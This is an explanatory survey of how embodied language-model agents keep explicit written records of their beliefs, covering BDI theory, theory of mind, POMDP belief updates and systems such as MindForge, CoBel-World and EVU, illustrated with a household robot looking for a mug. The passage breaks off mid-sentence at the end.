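# Explicit belief representations in embodied language-model agents

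## What it means for an embodied agent to hold beliefs

An embodied agent is a program that perceives and acts through a body, real or simulated. Household robots are examples, and so are characters that a program steers through a computer game. Many researchers now build such agents around large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. The model reads a description of what the agent has just seen and writes the next action. Because the agent sees only part of its world at a time, it has to act on what it takes to be true, which may be wrong. An explicit belief representation is a written record of what the agent takes to be true. It is stored outside the model's weights (the learned numbers that fix the model's behaviour), where a person or another program can read and change it.

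Suppose a household robot and its human partner want to put a mug on the dining table. The robot passes the kitchen, sees a mug on the counter and drives on to the living room to fetch a tray. While it is there, the partner moves the mug to the nightstand in the bedroom. The robot comes back with the tray and heads for the kitchen.

The camera image of the counter was a percept, which is sensory input at one moment, before interpretation. The robot used it to form the belief that the mug is in the kitchen. Its desire is a state of the world it is trying to bring about, in this case a mug on the dining table. Its intention is the course of action it has committed to, driving to the kitchen and picking up the mug, and its actions are the movements it makes. These are all consistent with one another, but the robot will still fail, even with a better gripper or a better route, because its belief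 was true when formed and is now false.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The vocabulary comes from the philosophy of action. Bratman (1987) gave intentions a role of their own, as elements of partial plans that shape a person's later reasoning as well as their conduct. Most philosophers before him had taken an intention to be some combination of beliefs and desires. Plans are useful to robots and people alike because thinking takes time. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) pointed out in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change and undermine the assumptions behind the deliberation. A plan shortens deliberation by limiting what the agent has to consider. Once a robot has settled on fetching the mug from the kitchen, it only has to work out how to get there, and it can discard options that conflict with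 going.

But a plan that nothing could overturn would be useless, so their design pairs a filter, which screens out incompatible options, with an override that reopens the plan under stated conditions. Setting those conditions takes judgement, because a robot would get little benefit from a plan it reconsidered at every unexpected noise, but if it never reconsidered, it would keep searching the kitchen counter.

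*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) turned these ideas into a formal logic of belief, desire and intention (BDI). In this logic, an agent believes a statement if it is true in every world the agent considers possible. Desires may conflict, but goals, which are the desires the agent has chosen, must be consistent with one another and achievable as far as the agent believes. Intentions have equal standing with beliefs and goals. An agent need not intend everything it believes will follow from what it intends, so someone who believes that a filling always hurts can intend to have the tooth filled without intending the pain. The logic also distinguishes trying and failing from not trying at all. If the robot reaches for the mug and closes its gripper on air, it has acted on its intention and gained information it would not have had without reaching.

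Four years later, Rao and Georgeff (1995) returned to the case in *BDI Agents*, this time arguing from engineering. They described an air-traffic system under test at Sydney airport, which had to sequence arriving aircraft as the wind shifted. The system received wind readings only from some aircraft at some places and times, so no single reading could establish the overall wind conditions. It therefore needed a component that stored its information and changed after each new reading, which they called its beliefs. This component could be a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions. In this sense, saying that a robot has beliefs describes part of its program and does not imply that the robot has experiences. They chose the word "belief" over "knowledge" because the stored information only had to be likely, and a faulty sensor could make it false.

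They also distinguished agents by how they give up intentions. In the mug example, a blindly committed robot refuses any change of belief that would conflict with its plan, so it keeps looking in the kitchen. A single-minded robot changes its belief when it sees the empty counter, and drops the plan. An open-minded robot will also drop the plan if its desires change, for instance because the partner now wants a glass.

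### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

The robot shares the house with a partner who knows where the mug is. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behavior from them. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff's *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (1978). They called this ability a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because inferring them yields predictions. They showed a chimpanzee videotapes of a human actor struggling with a problem, such as a locked cage, and then offered it photographs, one of which showed a solution. The chimpanzee consistently chose the photograph of the solution.

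That result leaves open whether the animal grasped what the actor believed. Bloom and German (2000) explain the difficulty, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett raised in 1978. If you know the chocolate is in the basket and see someone hunting for food, you can predict that they will look in the basket without thinking about their mind. But if they falsely believe the chocolate is elsewhere, a prediction based on their belief will differ from one based on where the chocolate is. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, describe the classic test. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, his mother moves it to a drawer, and the child watching has to say where Maxi will look. Three-year-olds typically answer "the drawer", where the chocolate is. Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies and found that children move from below chance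 to above chance over the preschool years, in every country covered and under many variations of the task.

In the mug example, the robot is in Maxi's position. A partner who keeps track of what the robot has seen will expect it to go to the kitchen, and can call out that the mug has moved. If the robot moves the mug instead, it has to keep track of what its partner has seen. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a review of work on social understanding in embodied agents, distinguishes a physical world model, which covers properties like position and material, from a mental world model, which adds what people believe, intend and feel. The mental model depends on the physical one because people form their beliefs by perceiving the physical world.

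How an agent should fill in the mental part is disputed. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes the main rival accounts of how people do it. One holds that people apply a learned or inborn theory of how minds work, which for some supporters means choosing a class of cognitive models such as belief-desire-intention. The other holds that people simulate another person by running their own reasoning with that person's beliefs and desires. Both methods need the other person's beliefs as an input. A robot that simulated its partner using its own beliefs would expect the partner to look for the mug in the kitchen, even though the partner had left it in the bedroom minutes earlier.

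### Belief as a probability

"The mug is in the kitchen" is an all-or-nothing statement. Decision theorists use a graded notion, and their standard setting is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a model from operations research that Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, applied to problems in artificial intelligence. It has these parts:

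- a set of possible states of the world, such as "mug in kitchen" and "mug in bedroom";
- a set of actions and a set of observations;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- an observation function Z(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′;
- a reward R(s, a), which scores each action in each state.

The agent never sees the state. It has only its history h_t, everything it has observed and done up to time t. Its belief state assigns a probability to every possible state given that history:

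b_t(s) = P(s_t = s | h_t)

After an action a and a new observation o, Bayes' rule gives the next belief state:

b_{t+1}(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) × Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b_t(s) ÷ P(o | b_t, a)

The agent works out where the mug might be after the action, weights each possibility by how well it accounts for the observation, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

As the robot returns with the tray, its memory places the mug on the kitchen counter. Its estimate also accounts for the partner moving things, so it assigns a probability of 0.6 to the kitchen and 0.4 to the bedroom. The robot then searches the kitchen and finds nothing. A kitchen search finds the mug 80% of the time when it is there, so the probability that the mug is in the kitchen and the robot missed it is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The probability that the mug is in the bedroom and the kitchen search finds nothing is 0.4 × 1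 = 0.40. These sum to 0.52, so the probability for the kitchen falls to 0.12/0.52, or about 0.23, and the probability for the bedroom rises to about 0.77.

If searches are equally reliable in both rooms, the new probabilities change where the robot should search. Before the first search, the kitchen offered a 48% chance of success and the bedroom 32%. Now a second kitchen search would succeed about 18% of the time and a bedroom search about 62%.

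An agent can forget its history if its belief state holds the correct probability of each possible current state given that history. The expected reward of an action and the chance of each next observation depend on the past only through these probabilities. The next belief state follows from the current one, the action and the observation. If two histories lead to the same belief state, any plan has the same expected future reward after either.

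That argument holds only if T and Z describe the world correctly. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, present the method as one for an agent with a complete model of its environment. Suppose the robot's model omits the partner and assumes that mugs stay where they are. Having seen the mug on the counter, the robot starts with a probability of 1 that it is in the kitchen. An empty search multiplies that by 0.2, but the bedroom has probability 0, so rescaling returns the kitchen to 1 however often the robot searches. Now suppose the model includes a one-in-ten chance that the partner has carried the mug to the bedroom. The robot starts with 0.9 for the kitchen, which falls to about 0.64 after one empty search and, if the searches fail independently, to about 0.26 after a second. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the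 first robot can't correct its belief because its model doesn't allow for another person moving the mug.

Exact belief states also require a lot of computation. Boutilier and Poole make this point in *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes using Compact Representations*, while noting that such states allow an agent to act optimally without consulting the past. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller likewise note that in large problems, computing a full belief state, or even writing one down, becomes intractable. Even in a small house, ten objects that could each be in any of twenty places give about ten trillion possible states.

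### Implicit beliefs and written ones

Most agents built on language models don't compute a belief state. The usual design comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At each step, the model reads a prompt containing every observation and action so far, then produces the next action. *ReAct* also lets the model produce thoughts, which are sentences of reasoning that change nothing in the world but are added to the prompt and so inform later steps. With one or two worked examples in the prompt, a ReAct agent beat agents trained on thousands of tasks by 34 percentage points on simulated household chores.

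The history in such a prompt contains everything the belief state depends on, but the model still has to infer what that history implies about the present again at each step. Researchers call the result an implicit belief. This inference can fail even when the prompt contains all the evidence. In one example from Yao and colleagues, a version of the agent without thoughts keeps acting as though a pepper shaker were in a sink, although the text in its prompt shows that it is not. Thoughts help, and some of them state beliefs, but nothing requires the model to write a belief down or revise an old one.

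The alternative is for the agent to maintain a current statement of its beliefs. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) proposes an agent that keeps a summary in plain language and rewrites it at each step from the previous summary, the last action and the new observation. The Bayesian update uses the same inputs, but here a language model does the updating by writing sentences, and nothing guarantees that it weighs the evidence correctly. Other designs use a belief graph, which records items and the relations between them, such as a mug "on" a counter.

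The most immediate gain from an explicit belief record is that people can inspect it. If the robot goes to the wrong room, its owner can open the record, see that it lists the mug as being in the kitchen, and correct the entry. Finding out what an agent believes implicitly takes an experiment. Wang and colleagues, for example, appended yes-or-no questions to the agent's history and compared the scores the model gave to "yes" and "no". The difference is one of degree, since people can also read and edit a ReAct agent's thoughts, but those thoughts are scattered through a long transcript and may be out of date.

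Keeping a record of beliefs instead of a full history can also shorten prompts. If every step adds 50 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), the hundredth prompt contains about 5,000 tokens of history. A record grows only with the number of things worth tracking, so in a small flat it may stay at a few hundred tokens however long the robot works. A record can also include other agents' beliefs. If the robot moves the mug from the kitchen to the bedroom while its partner is away, it can enter "bedroom" under its own beliefs and "kitchen" under the partner's without contradiction.

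But the agent has to spend computation on writing the record, and someone has to decide what belongs in it. An error in the record can also persist beyond the step that produced it. Language models already show belief inertia, a tendency to keep a prior belief after an observation contradicts it, and a written record may carry the mistake into later steps, where it looks like established fact. Writing a belief down also does not ensure that the model acts on it.

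A subtler problem is that a short written summary loses information, so it cannot replace the history as a correct belief state can. Rao and Georgeff made a similar simplification in 1995 when they reduced probabilities to whether the agent believes something or not. Under that rule, a robot that is 60% sure the mug is in the kitchen and a robot that is 95% sure both write "mug: kitchen". One empty search should lower their confidence to 23% and 79% respectively, so the first should try the bedroom and the second should search the kitchen again. Their records are identical unless they also include how sure each robot was or when it last saw the mug. Keeping the full history next to the record restores the lost detail but also keeps the prompt long.

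### The test worlds

Much of this research runs in simulation, and often in text alone. Wang and colleagues, for example, give their agents instructions and observations as sentences, to study reasoning apart from perception. A text world hands the agent a percept that is already half interpreted ("you see a mug on the counter"), so success there says little about whether a robot's camera would have picked out the mug. Five settings come up repeatedly:

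- Minecraft is an open-ended computer game in which agents gather materials and craft tools in a world made of blocks. MindForge, a framework for agents that keep written beliefs about themselves and their partners, works in it.
- ALFWorld is a text game of household chores, such as finding an object, cleaning it and putting it away.
- VirtualHome simulates everyday activities in furnished apartments.
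- PARTNR sets a robot and a human partner household tasks in ordinary language, which makes it the closest of the five to the mug example.
- Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints. It involves no body and no rooms, but a player who ignores what the others know will play badly, so it isolates reasoning about partners.

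## Choosing what the belief graph records

The designer of a robot's belief graph has to decide which items go into it, which relations connect them and what notes accompany each belief. In the mug example, the items might be the mug, the tray, the table, the rooms, the robot and its partner. The designer also has to choose whether the entries are sentences, symbols or probabilities.

A record that covers too little makes the robot repeat its work. If it lists only the objects in the first request, the robot will drive past a tray without recording it and have to search for it if a later request needs it. But the robot has to keep every extra relation up to date. Ten objects and five relations, such as "in", "on", "near", "left of" and "holds", allow 450 possible entries, one for each relation and ordered pair of objects. If the robot records only each object's location, it needs ten entries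 and has to change only one when somebody moves a mug.

One option is to choose what to record based on the agent's current task. *Beyond Memory* (2026) describes PoS, an agent that records the entities, states and relations that matter to that task. A robot should also record where it has looked. If it searches part of a kitchen for a mug and doesn't find it, that is evidence about the mug's location, but there is no new object to record, so the graph needs an entry such as "kitchen: searched in part".

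### Linking percepts, beliefs, desires and actions

A belief graph can also show how the agent's own states depend on one another. MindForge, the Minecraft framework, takes these links from the BigToM template. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues devised the template to generate test questions for language models, not to run agents (*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, 2023).

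In one of their stories, a barista called Noor wants to make a drink with oat milk. She fills a pitcher with it, so she believes the pitcher contains oat milk. A coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. This swap is what they call the causal event, a change in the world that she may or may not perceive. If Noor sees the swap, her belief should change and she should start again with a clean pitcher. If she misses it, she will pour the milk as planned.

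In the template, percepts determine beliefs, and beliefs and desires together determine actions. Somebody who knows what Noor saw and what she wants can therefore predict what she will do by going through her possible beliefs:

P(action | percept, desire) = Σ_belief P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief | percept)

This formula does not include the pitcher's actual contents. They affect Noor's action only through what she perceives, so the same formula predicts that the robot will drive to the kitchen for a mug that is in the bedroom. Gandhi and colleagues also test the reverse inference, giving the model Noor's action and asking what she must believe. They consider this harder because the model has to work out both what she saw and what she concluded from it. GPT-4 filled in 200 copies of the template with different characters and events, and combining the sentences of each copy in 25 ways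 produced 5,000 test items.

Some evidence suggests that spelling out the links helps a model reason. In *Constrained Reasoning Chains for Enhancing Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models*, Lin, Chan and colleagues (2024) prompted models to write down a character's percept, belief and desire before predicting the action. The prompt also defined each term and stated what it depends on. On BigToM questions about the actions of characters with false beliefs, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 35.5% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, worse than guessing between the two answers. It scored 58% with SimToM, a two-step prompt for taking the character's perspective, and 77% with the full chain. GPT-4, a stronger model, scored 87.5%, 92.5% and 96.5% with the same three methods. It had less to gain, and the same may be true of newer models.

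Answering questions about a story is easier than keeping a record of beliefs while acting. The story's author decides what happened and what the character saw, and each story centers on one event and one belief. A household robot has many beliefs at once and must work out for itself which ones a new percept affects. The template shows how the kinds of state depend on one another, but it does not specify how to store beliefs, date them or weigh them against each other.

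### Four kinds of belief in MindForge

In *MindForge*, Lică, Colle and colleagues (2024) extended Voyager, an earlier Minecraft agent that acts by writing short programs. Voyager works well with GPT-4, but when they replaced GPT-4 with smaller open models, it often failed to collect a single block of dirt. Some failures came from faulty code and others from false beliefs, such as the belief that digging up dirt requires a tool. Voyager has a component that criticises the agent's attempts, but it did not correct such mistakes.

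MindForge gives these beliefs a place of their own and divides them into four kinds:

- Perception beliefs describe the surroundings. The model forms them from data that the game's programming interface supplies.
- Task beliefs concern how to do the next job, and the model forms them by reflecting on its objectives.
- Interaction beliefs come from chat messages that arrive during a task.
- Partner beliefs describe what a collaborator believes, wants and is doing.

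A separate call to the language model produces each kind of belief from the current percepts, retrieved memories and the conversation so far. Each prompt can then cover a single task, but separate calls take more computation than one call, and the resulting beliefs can contradict each other. For example, a perception belief might place a mug in the kitchen while an interaction belief, formed from the partner's message, places it in the bedroom. Unless another step compares the two, the model that chooses the next action has to resolve the conflict.

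The compartments mostly divide beliefs by origin, so they roughly show where each belief came from. Inside each compartment, the beliefs are free text. One entry pairs the question of how to mine a log with the answer that it takes an axe. After a conversation with another agent, the answer changes to punching the tree with bare hands. The new entry does not record who supplied the correction, when, or how far to trust it.

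Agents in MindForge get desires from an automatic curriculum, inherited from Voyager, that proposes increasingly difficult tasks, and from their partners. A household robot would get most of its desires from people, and these can conflict. For example, one person may want the mug on the table while another wants it in the dishwasher. The record should then show which desire the robot has adopted. Rao and Georgeff distinguished goals from desires in this way.

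Lică and colleagues compared MindForge agents working alone with Voyager. With the small model Mistral-7B, the success rate for collecting dirt rose from 7% with Voyager to 37.5% with MindForge, and for collecting wood from 4% to 33.3%. The gains were less even with other models. Mixtral-8x7B improved from 27% to 50% on wood but only from 27% to 29% on dirt, and Llama 3.1-8B stayed at 7% on wood. MindForge also adds a memory of past failures, so the gains cannot all be attributed to the beliefs.

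### What the record loses when intentions are actions

In MindForge, an intention is the program that the model writes for the game to execute. Lică and colleagues therefore use "intention" and "action" interchangeably, following the BigToM template, which includes actions but not intentions. They acknowledge that the two differ in principle, since an intention is an internal commitment and behaviour may depart from it. Lin and colleagues also use one word for both the agent's committed choice and the resulting action.

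Treating the program as the intention does little harm when an agent writes a short program and runs it at once, but it can cause problems in longer tasks. If a robot's navigation program crashes on the way to the kitchen, the record no longer shows what the robot had committed to, and the next model call may pick a different goal. Bratman's account requires a commitment to guide later reasoning, so it has to outlast any single attempt. MindForge keeps failed programs and retrieves them when a similar task comes up. This may help the agent avoid repeating a mistake, but it does not record what the agent is still supposed to be doing.

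Merging intentions with actions also makes it harder to describe other people. A partner who walks towards the kitchen may be going to fetch the mug, wash their hands or answer the phone. The action is the same in each case, but only the intention to fetch the mug should stop the robot from fetching it. A separate field for intention takes only a few words: "intention: put the mug on the dining table; current action: drive to the kitchen; status: interrupted".

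### A symbolic language for beliefs

CoBel-World, a framework for teams of agents, replaces free text with a small formal language. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration*, modelled it on the languages that planning programs use. Its smallest unit is an atomic state, which has one of two forms:

- ⟨entity, relation, entity⟩, such as ⟨apple, IN, bedroom⟩;
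- ⟨entity, property, value⟩, such as ⟨bedroom, EXPLORED, part⟩.

The operator BEL turns a state into somebody's belief. "Alice BEL ⟨apple, IN, bedroom⟩" is a zero-order belief, meaning a belief about the world. BEL can also apply to another belief, as in "Alice BEL (Bob BEL ⟨apple, IN, bedroom⟩)". This is a first-order belief, meaning a belief about what a partner believes. When Bob messages Alice that he has found an apple in the bedroom, CoBel-World records it in this second form to keep Bob's report separate from what Alice has seen herself.

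In the system built by Wang, Wu and colleagues, two agents agree on a vocabulary for their beliefs before they start work. The first reads the task description, lists the types of entity and relation it expects to need, and proposes patterns for beliefs with variables in place of names. The second checks the list for formatting errors and gaps, such as a missing entry for the agent's own position, and the first then revises it. The researchers chose this procedure because an agent that builds its beliefs alone is prone to hallucination, the production of false statements. Their prompts forbid beliefs that go beyond the task description, which keeps the record short but may leave the agents without a pattern for something the description does not mention.

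The table shows the mug example in both forms, after the partner reports moving the mug but before the robot revises its own belief.

| What the record covers | Sentences, as in MindForge | Symbols, as in CoBel-World |
|---|---|---|
| Where the mug is | "The mug is on the kitchen counter." | robot BEL ⟨mug, IN, kitchen⟩ |
| Where the robot has looked | "I have seen part of the kitchen." | robot BEL ⟨kitchen, EXPLORED, part⟩ |
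| What the partner believes | "My partner thinks the mug is in the bedroom." | robot BEL (partner BEL ⟨mug, IN, bedroom⟩) |
| What the robot wants | "I want the mug to be on the dining table." | ON(mug, dining table), supplied with the task |

An ordinary program can check the symbols for contradictions. Given a rule that a mug can be in only one room at a time, it will find that ⟨mug, IN, kitchen⟩ and ⟨mug, IN, bedroom⟩ cannot both be true. Finding the same conflict between two sentences usually takes another call to a language model. But the symbols can express only what their vocabulary allows. "The mug is behind the toaster and its handle is loose" needs a relation and a property that the vocabulary may lack. Liu and colleagues describe the trade-off more generally, saying that symbolic beliefs let researchers trace an agent's reasoning but are less flexible.

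The model can also make mistakes when it translates messages into symbols. In one failure that Wang, Wu and colleagues report, Alice told Bob that she would continue exploring the office and carry objects to the bed. The model recorded that Alice believed the bed was in the office. This error is visible only when the entry is compared with Alice's message, so anyone checking the entry needs to know which message it came from.

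### Source, confidence and last observation

CoBel-World's grammar has no place for where a belief came from, how sure the agent is or when it last checked. MindForge's stored entry about mining a log lacks them as well. With all three notes, the robot's belief about the mug might read:

⟨mug, IN, kitchen⟩; source: own camera; confidence: 95%; last observed: step 12

Recording the source of a belief helps the robot check it and decide what else to doubt if it proves wrong. If the camera turns out to confuse mugs with jars, the robot should review every belief that rests on the camera and leave alone those that came from its partner. Recording the source also prevents double counting. Suppose the robot tells its partner that the mug is in the kitchen, and the partner later repeats this. Without a record of where the partner's information came from, the robot would take the remark as independent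 confirmation of its own belief.

Confidence matters because it can change where the robot should search next, as it did for the two robots that both wrote "mug: kitchen".

Recording the step of the last observation lets the robot calculate how much its confidence should have fallen since then. Suppose there is a 1% chance at each step that somebody moves the mug out of the kitchen, and ignore the chance that they bring it back. If the robot was 95% sure at step 12, it should be 0.95 × 0.99^46, or about 60%, sure by step 58. A sofa hardly ever moves, so a belief about the sofa that started at 95% would still be at nearly 95%. The robot could instead reduce the stored confidence at every step, but that would make the calculation hard to correct later. With the original confidence and step stored, a robot that learns its partner was out all morning can redo the calculation and conclude that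 the mug has probably stayed where it was.

Language models may handle words better than exact percentages. In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) record beliefs as single claims in plain language, each with one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. They argue that an ordinary summary reduces a range of possibilities to the single most likely one. With labeled claims, an agent can keep both "the mug is in the kitchen (probable)" and "the mug is in the bedroom (possible)", while a summary would tend to mention only the kitchen. The labels are coarser than percentages and do not record a source or a step, but a designer could add both.

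### Learning the structure instead of writing it

People have to decide what goes into all these records. A neural network could instead learn its own representation of beliefs, and the 2025 review *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* describes this as increasingly popular. The review also notes that extracting knowledge from such a network is hard, so the agent's owner would no longer be able to open the record and correct it.

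*CausalMind* (Lejeune, 2025), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, where researchers also developed MindForge, tried to get the benefits of both. Lejeune objected that a language model filling in a causal template only imitates causal reasoning and can still hallucinate, so he replaced the template with a trained model. The model converts sentences about the agent's belief, desire and intention into numbers, maps these onto variables meant to capture causes, adjusts the variables after a new observation and turns the result back into sentences. The system handled only one belief at a time because it had trouble reconstructing longer texts.

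The trained model's updates depended almost entirely on the previous action and made little use of beliefs or desires, so it did not learn the intended structure. Lejeune traced much of the problem to his 200,000 synthetic training examples, about 90% of which had "Move Around" as the next action. The model predicted actions with an accuracy of 0.95 overall, but this fell to 0.36 on the examples where some other action was correct. It was also poor at recognising finished tasks, with an accuracy of 0.20 on examples where the agent had reached its goal.

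Lejeune then tested whole agents in iTHOR, a simulated home. Working alone, CausalMind picked up an egg in 80% of attempts, against 90% for his reimplementation of MindForge. It never fried the egg, which MindForge did in 20% of attempts. Neither could serve a fried egg with toast. CausalMind's successes were partly luck, because a language model translated its output into commands and sometimes turned a prediction close to "Move Around" into a more useful action. The failure reflects one set of training data more than the idea of learning causes. The same experiment modestly supports MindForge's template, since Voyager picked up the egg in only 50% of attempts and never fried it.

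ADAM, another Minecraft agent, learns a different kind of structure and does so more successfully. Yu and Lu (2025), in *ADAM*, had it build a graph of which items each action requires and produces. They hid the names of the actions behind letters, so that the agent could not rely on what its language model already knew about them. For each action, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. It performs the action several times and records which items it loses and gains.
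2. A language model proposes which items were needed and which were produced.
3. The agent repeats the action with one proposed requirement missing. If the product never appears, the requirement stays in the graph. If the product still appears, the agent deletes the link.

In one example, the language model proposes that making planks requires a log and a crafting table. The link between planks and the log is kept because no planks appear without the log, but the link to the table is removed because planks still appear without it.

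The finished graph differed from the correct one by about two links on average, compared with 32 for an empty graph. Much of this accuracy came from examining one action at a time and using the order of events. Without those two techniques, the error rose to about 19 links. Other agents that used both techniques came within four or five links of the correct graph without experiments of the third kind. ADAM's advantage was clearest when Yu and Lu changed the game's crafting recipes so that the language model's prior knowledge was wrong, because only ADAM still obtained diamonds.

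ADAM's graph records rules of the world, such as "planks require a log", rather than temporary facts, such as where the mug is now. MindForge's task beliefs are also about rules, and an experiment like ADAM's would have exposed the false belief that mining a log takes an axe. A household robot needs both rules and facts, but it would have trouble learning the rules by ADAM's method. To test whether a dishwasher works without a tablet, for example, it could not repeatedly restart the kitchen with chosen items, as Yu and Lu could restart Minecraft.

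### How much the form matters

Recording probabilities takes the most preparation. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes a system that keeps, outside the language model, a probability for every state in a finite list. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026), a program computes such probabilities for simple text games and describes the result to the model in ordinary language. The researchers wrote the list of states and the update rules by hand. They present this as a way to test whether such beliefs help, not as a method that would scale.

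A designer can shorten the list by storing a separate set of probabilities for each object. Ten objects and twenty places then take only 200 numbers, instead of one for each of the ten trillion joint arrangements, but the record no longer shows which objects move together. If the partner has put the mug on the tray, a robot that finds the tray should be able to infer where the mug is, and separate probabilities cannot express that connection.

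CoBel-World provides the most direct comparison of symbols with sentences. Wang, Wu and colleagues ran the comparison with GPT-4o on household tasks for two agents. The full system took an average of 52 steps to finish. When the agents kept their beliefs in ordinary sentences instead of symbols, the average rose to 55, about 6% more. Removing the component that updates beliefs and predicts the partner's plans raised it to 68, 31% more than the full system. Updating beliefs and predicting plans therefore mattered far more than the notation, and a three-step difference is small for a test set of ten episodes. The agents also received the names, locations and states of objects directly from the simulator, which had already done much of the work of turning a scene into symbols. The gap might be larger or smaller for a robot that starts from camera images.

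MindForge's comparison supports the same conclusion, though it concerns the agent's model of its partner. Lică and colleagues replaced their structured record with a two-step perspective-taking prompt, which Lin and colleagues had outperformed by 19 percentage points on story questions with GPT-3.5-Turbo. In Minecraft, after three rounds of conversation, agents with the structured record mined iron in 62% of trials, compared with 58% for agents with the prompt, and crafted a pickaxe in 45%, compared with 41%. With 24 trials per task, each gap amounts to one extra success. The models and tasks differ, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but a method that improves answers about beliefs evidently need not improve actions by as much.

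The evidence for recording confidence is somewhat stronger. Singh and colleagues trained one small model to maintain labelled claims and another to act on them, then tested the pair on text adventure games. With a three-billion-parameter model, the pair completed 72.8% of tasks, compared with 37.3% for an agent that kept a compact running memory and 58.3% for one trained to choose actions directly. These agents differed in more than their notes, so the labels cannot explain the whole gap. With a newer four-billion-parameter model, the pair's average lead over the direct agent shrank to about five percentage points, and the direct agent did better on cooking tasks, completing 75.5% to the pair's 69%.

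Singh and colleagues also tested their design with parts removed. Performance dropped meaningfully without the full range of certainty labels, but only slightly without the fixed slots for things like the agent's location and what it is carrying. On this evidence, a designer can reasonably start with short sentences, each with a source, a confidence label and a step, and use symbols only for relations that a program has to check, such as which room the mug is in.

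## Updating beliefs from percepts

When the robot returns to the kitchen with the tray, its record still lists the mug as on the counter, but its camera shows an empty counter. The update step has to combine the old record, the robot's last action and the new percept into a new record. Part of this is bookkeeping, such as changing the robot's position, but the rest takes inference, such as working out what the empty counter implies about where the mug is.

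To update an agent's record of its beliefs, a designer can prompt a language model to rewrite it, train a model to do so, or write an ordinary program that calculates the new beliefs and passes them to the model. The program can apply Bayes' rule exactly, but a language model may fail to use an observation it receives.

### Belief inertia

Wang and colleagues call this behaviour observational neglect. In their example, an agent that needs a knife sees one on a countertop, then reasons that it still has to find one and searches elsewhere. They found that neglect was the most common failure in unsuccessful ALFWorld runs. It affected both agents that worked from a prompt alone and agents trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward as the model practises a task.

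To find out what agents believed at such moments, they used their yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the mug in the kitchen?", and took the difference between the model's scores (logits) for the two answers:

s = score(yes) − score(no), given the history

This difference can mislead, because a model may lean towards "yes" on a question whatever has happened. They therefore asked the same question with an empty history, called that difference b, and subtracted it:

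β = s − b

The last step compares the result with the facts. If y is +1 when the correct answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", the True Belief Value is:

A = y × β

A positive value means that the agent's belief agrees with the world, and Wang and colleagues treat the size of the value as a rough guide to the agent's confidence.

Suppose the mug is in the bedroom, so the correct answer to the kitchen question is "no" and y is −1. Given the robot's history, the model scores "yes" at 4.0 and "no" at 1.5, so s is 2.5. With an empty history, the scores are 2.0 and 1.0, so the question's own bias, b, is 1.0. Subtracting b from s gives a β of 1.5, and A is −1.5, which means the robot wrongly believes the mug is in the kitchen. After the robot searches the kitchen, the scores change to 2.5 and 2.0, so s falls to 0.5. β is now −0.5 and A is +0.5, which means the search has corrected the belief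 even though "yes" still scores higher than "no".

Wang and colleagues checked the probe on 100 sampled cases by comparing it with the agent's next written thought. The two agreed in 96% of cases where the thought implied "no" and 92% where it implied "yes".

They then collected 100 cases of neglect in ALFWorld, from agents trained by reinforcement learning and agents trained to imitate example runs. In each case they probed the belief that the neglected observation should have changed, at three moments:

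- Before the agent acted, the True Belief Value was close to zero, so the agent had no strong view.
- After the agent acted but before it saw the result, the value was strongly negative.
- After the agent saw the result, the value rose slightly but stayed negative.

The agents formed a firm expectation as soon as they acted, and the observation barely weakened it. Wang and colleagues named this belief inertia. Because they had selected cases in which the agent's reasoning ignored the observation, a negative final value was almost guaranteed. It is more informative that the error was already present before the observation arrived. The 100 cases show how agents come to neglect observations, but not how often they update correctly.

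The agent may ignore the observation because it gets lost in a long prompt. To test this, Wang and colleagues cut the history to the last two turns, which included the observation. The agent still ignored it in 95% of the cases.

They also tested whether the false belief caused the failures by adding a description of the environment's true state to the history. The True Belief Value turned positive, and the agents completed markedly more of these tasks. The agents could evidently plan well enough once they had the facts. But the description may have contained more than the neglected observation did, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra information.

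### Prompting the model to check its expectations

Wang and colleagues' remedy is Estimate-Verify-Update, or EVU. Before the model rewrites its belief summary, it writes down what it expected to observe and compares that with what it did observe. In the mug example, it would write something like this:

1. Estimate: "I drove to the kitchen counter to pick up the mug, so I expected to see it there."
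2. Verify: "The counter is empty, which contradicts my belief."
3. Update: "I am at the kitchen counter, holding the tray. The mug is not on the counter, and I do not know where it is."

The model then plans and acts on the updated summary. The prompt limits the summary to the agent's position, what it is holding and the known status of objects that matter to the goal. The prompt also includes a list of past actions, but the summary replaces most of the transcript. EVU does not check the new summary any further, unlike PoS, which validates an update before accepting it.

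Comparing expectations with observations seems to matter. Wang and colleagues also tried having the model write its beliefs directly, repeat the observation before writing them, or reflect on its progress towards the goal. In most settings these variants beat an agent with no written beliefs, but EVU did better than all of them.

There is a discrepancy in how they describe the estimate. The text presents it as a prediction that the agent makes before it processes the new observation. The formula is:

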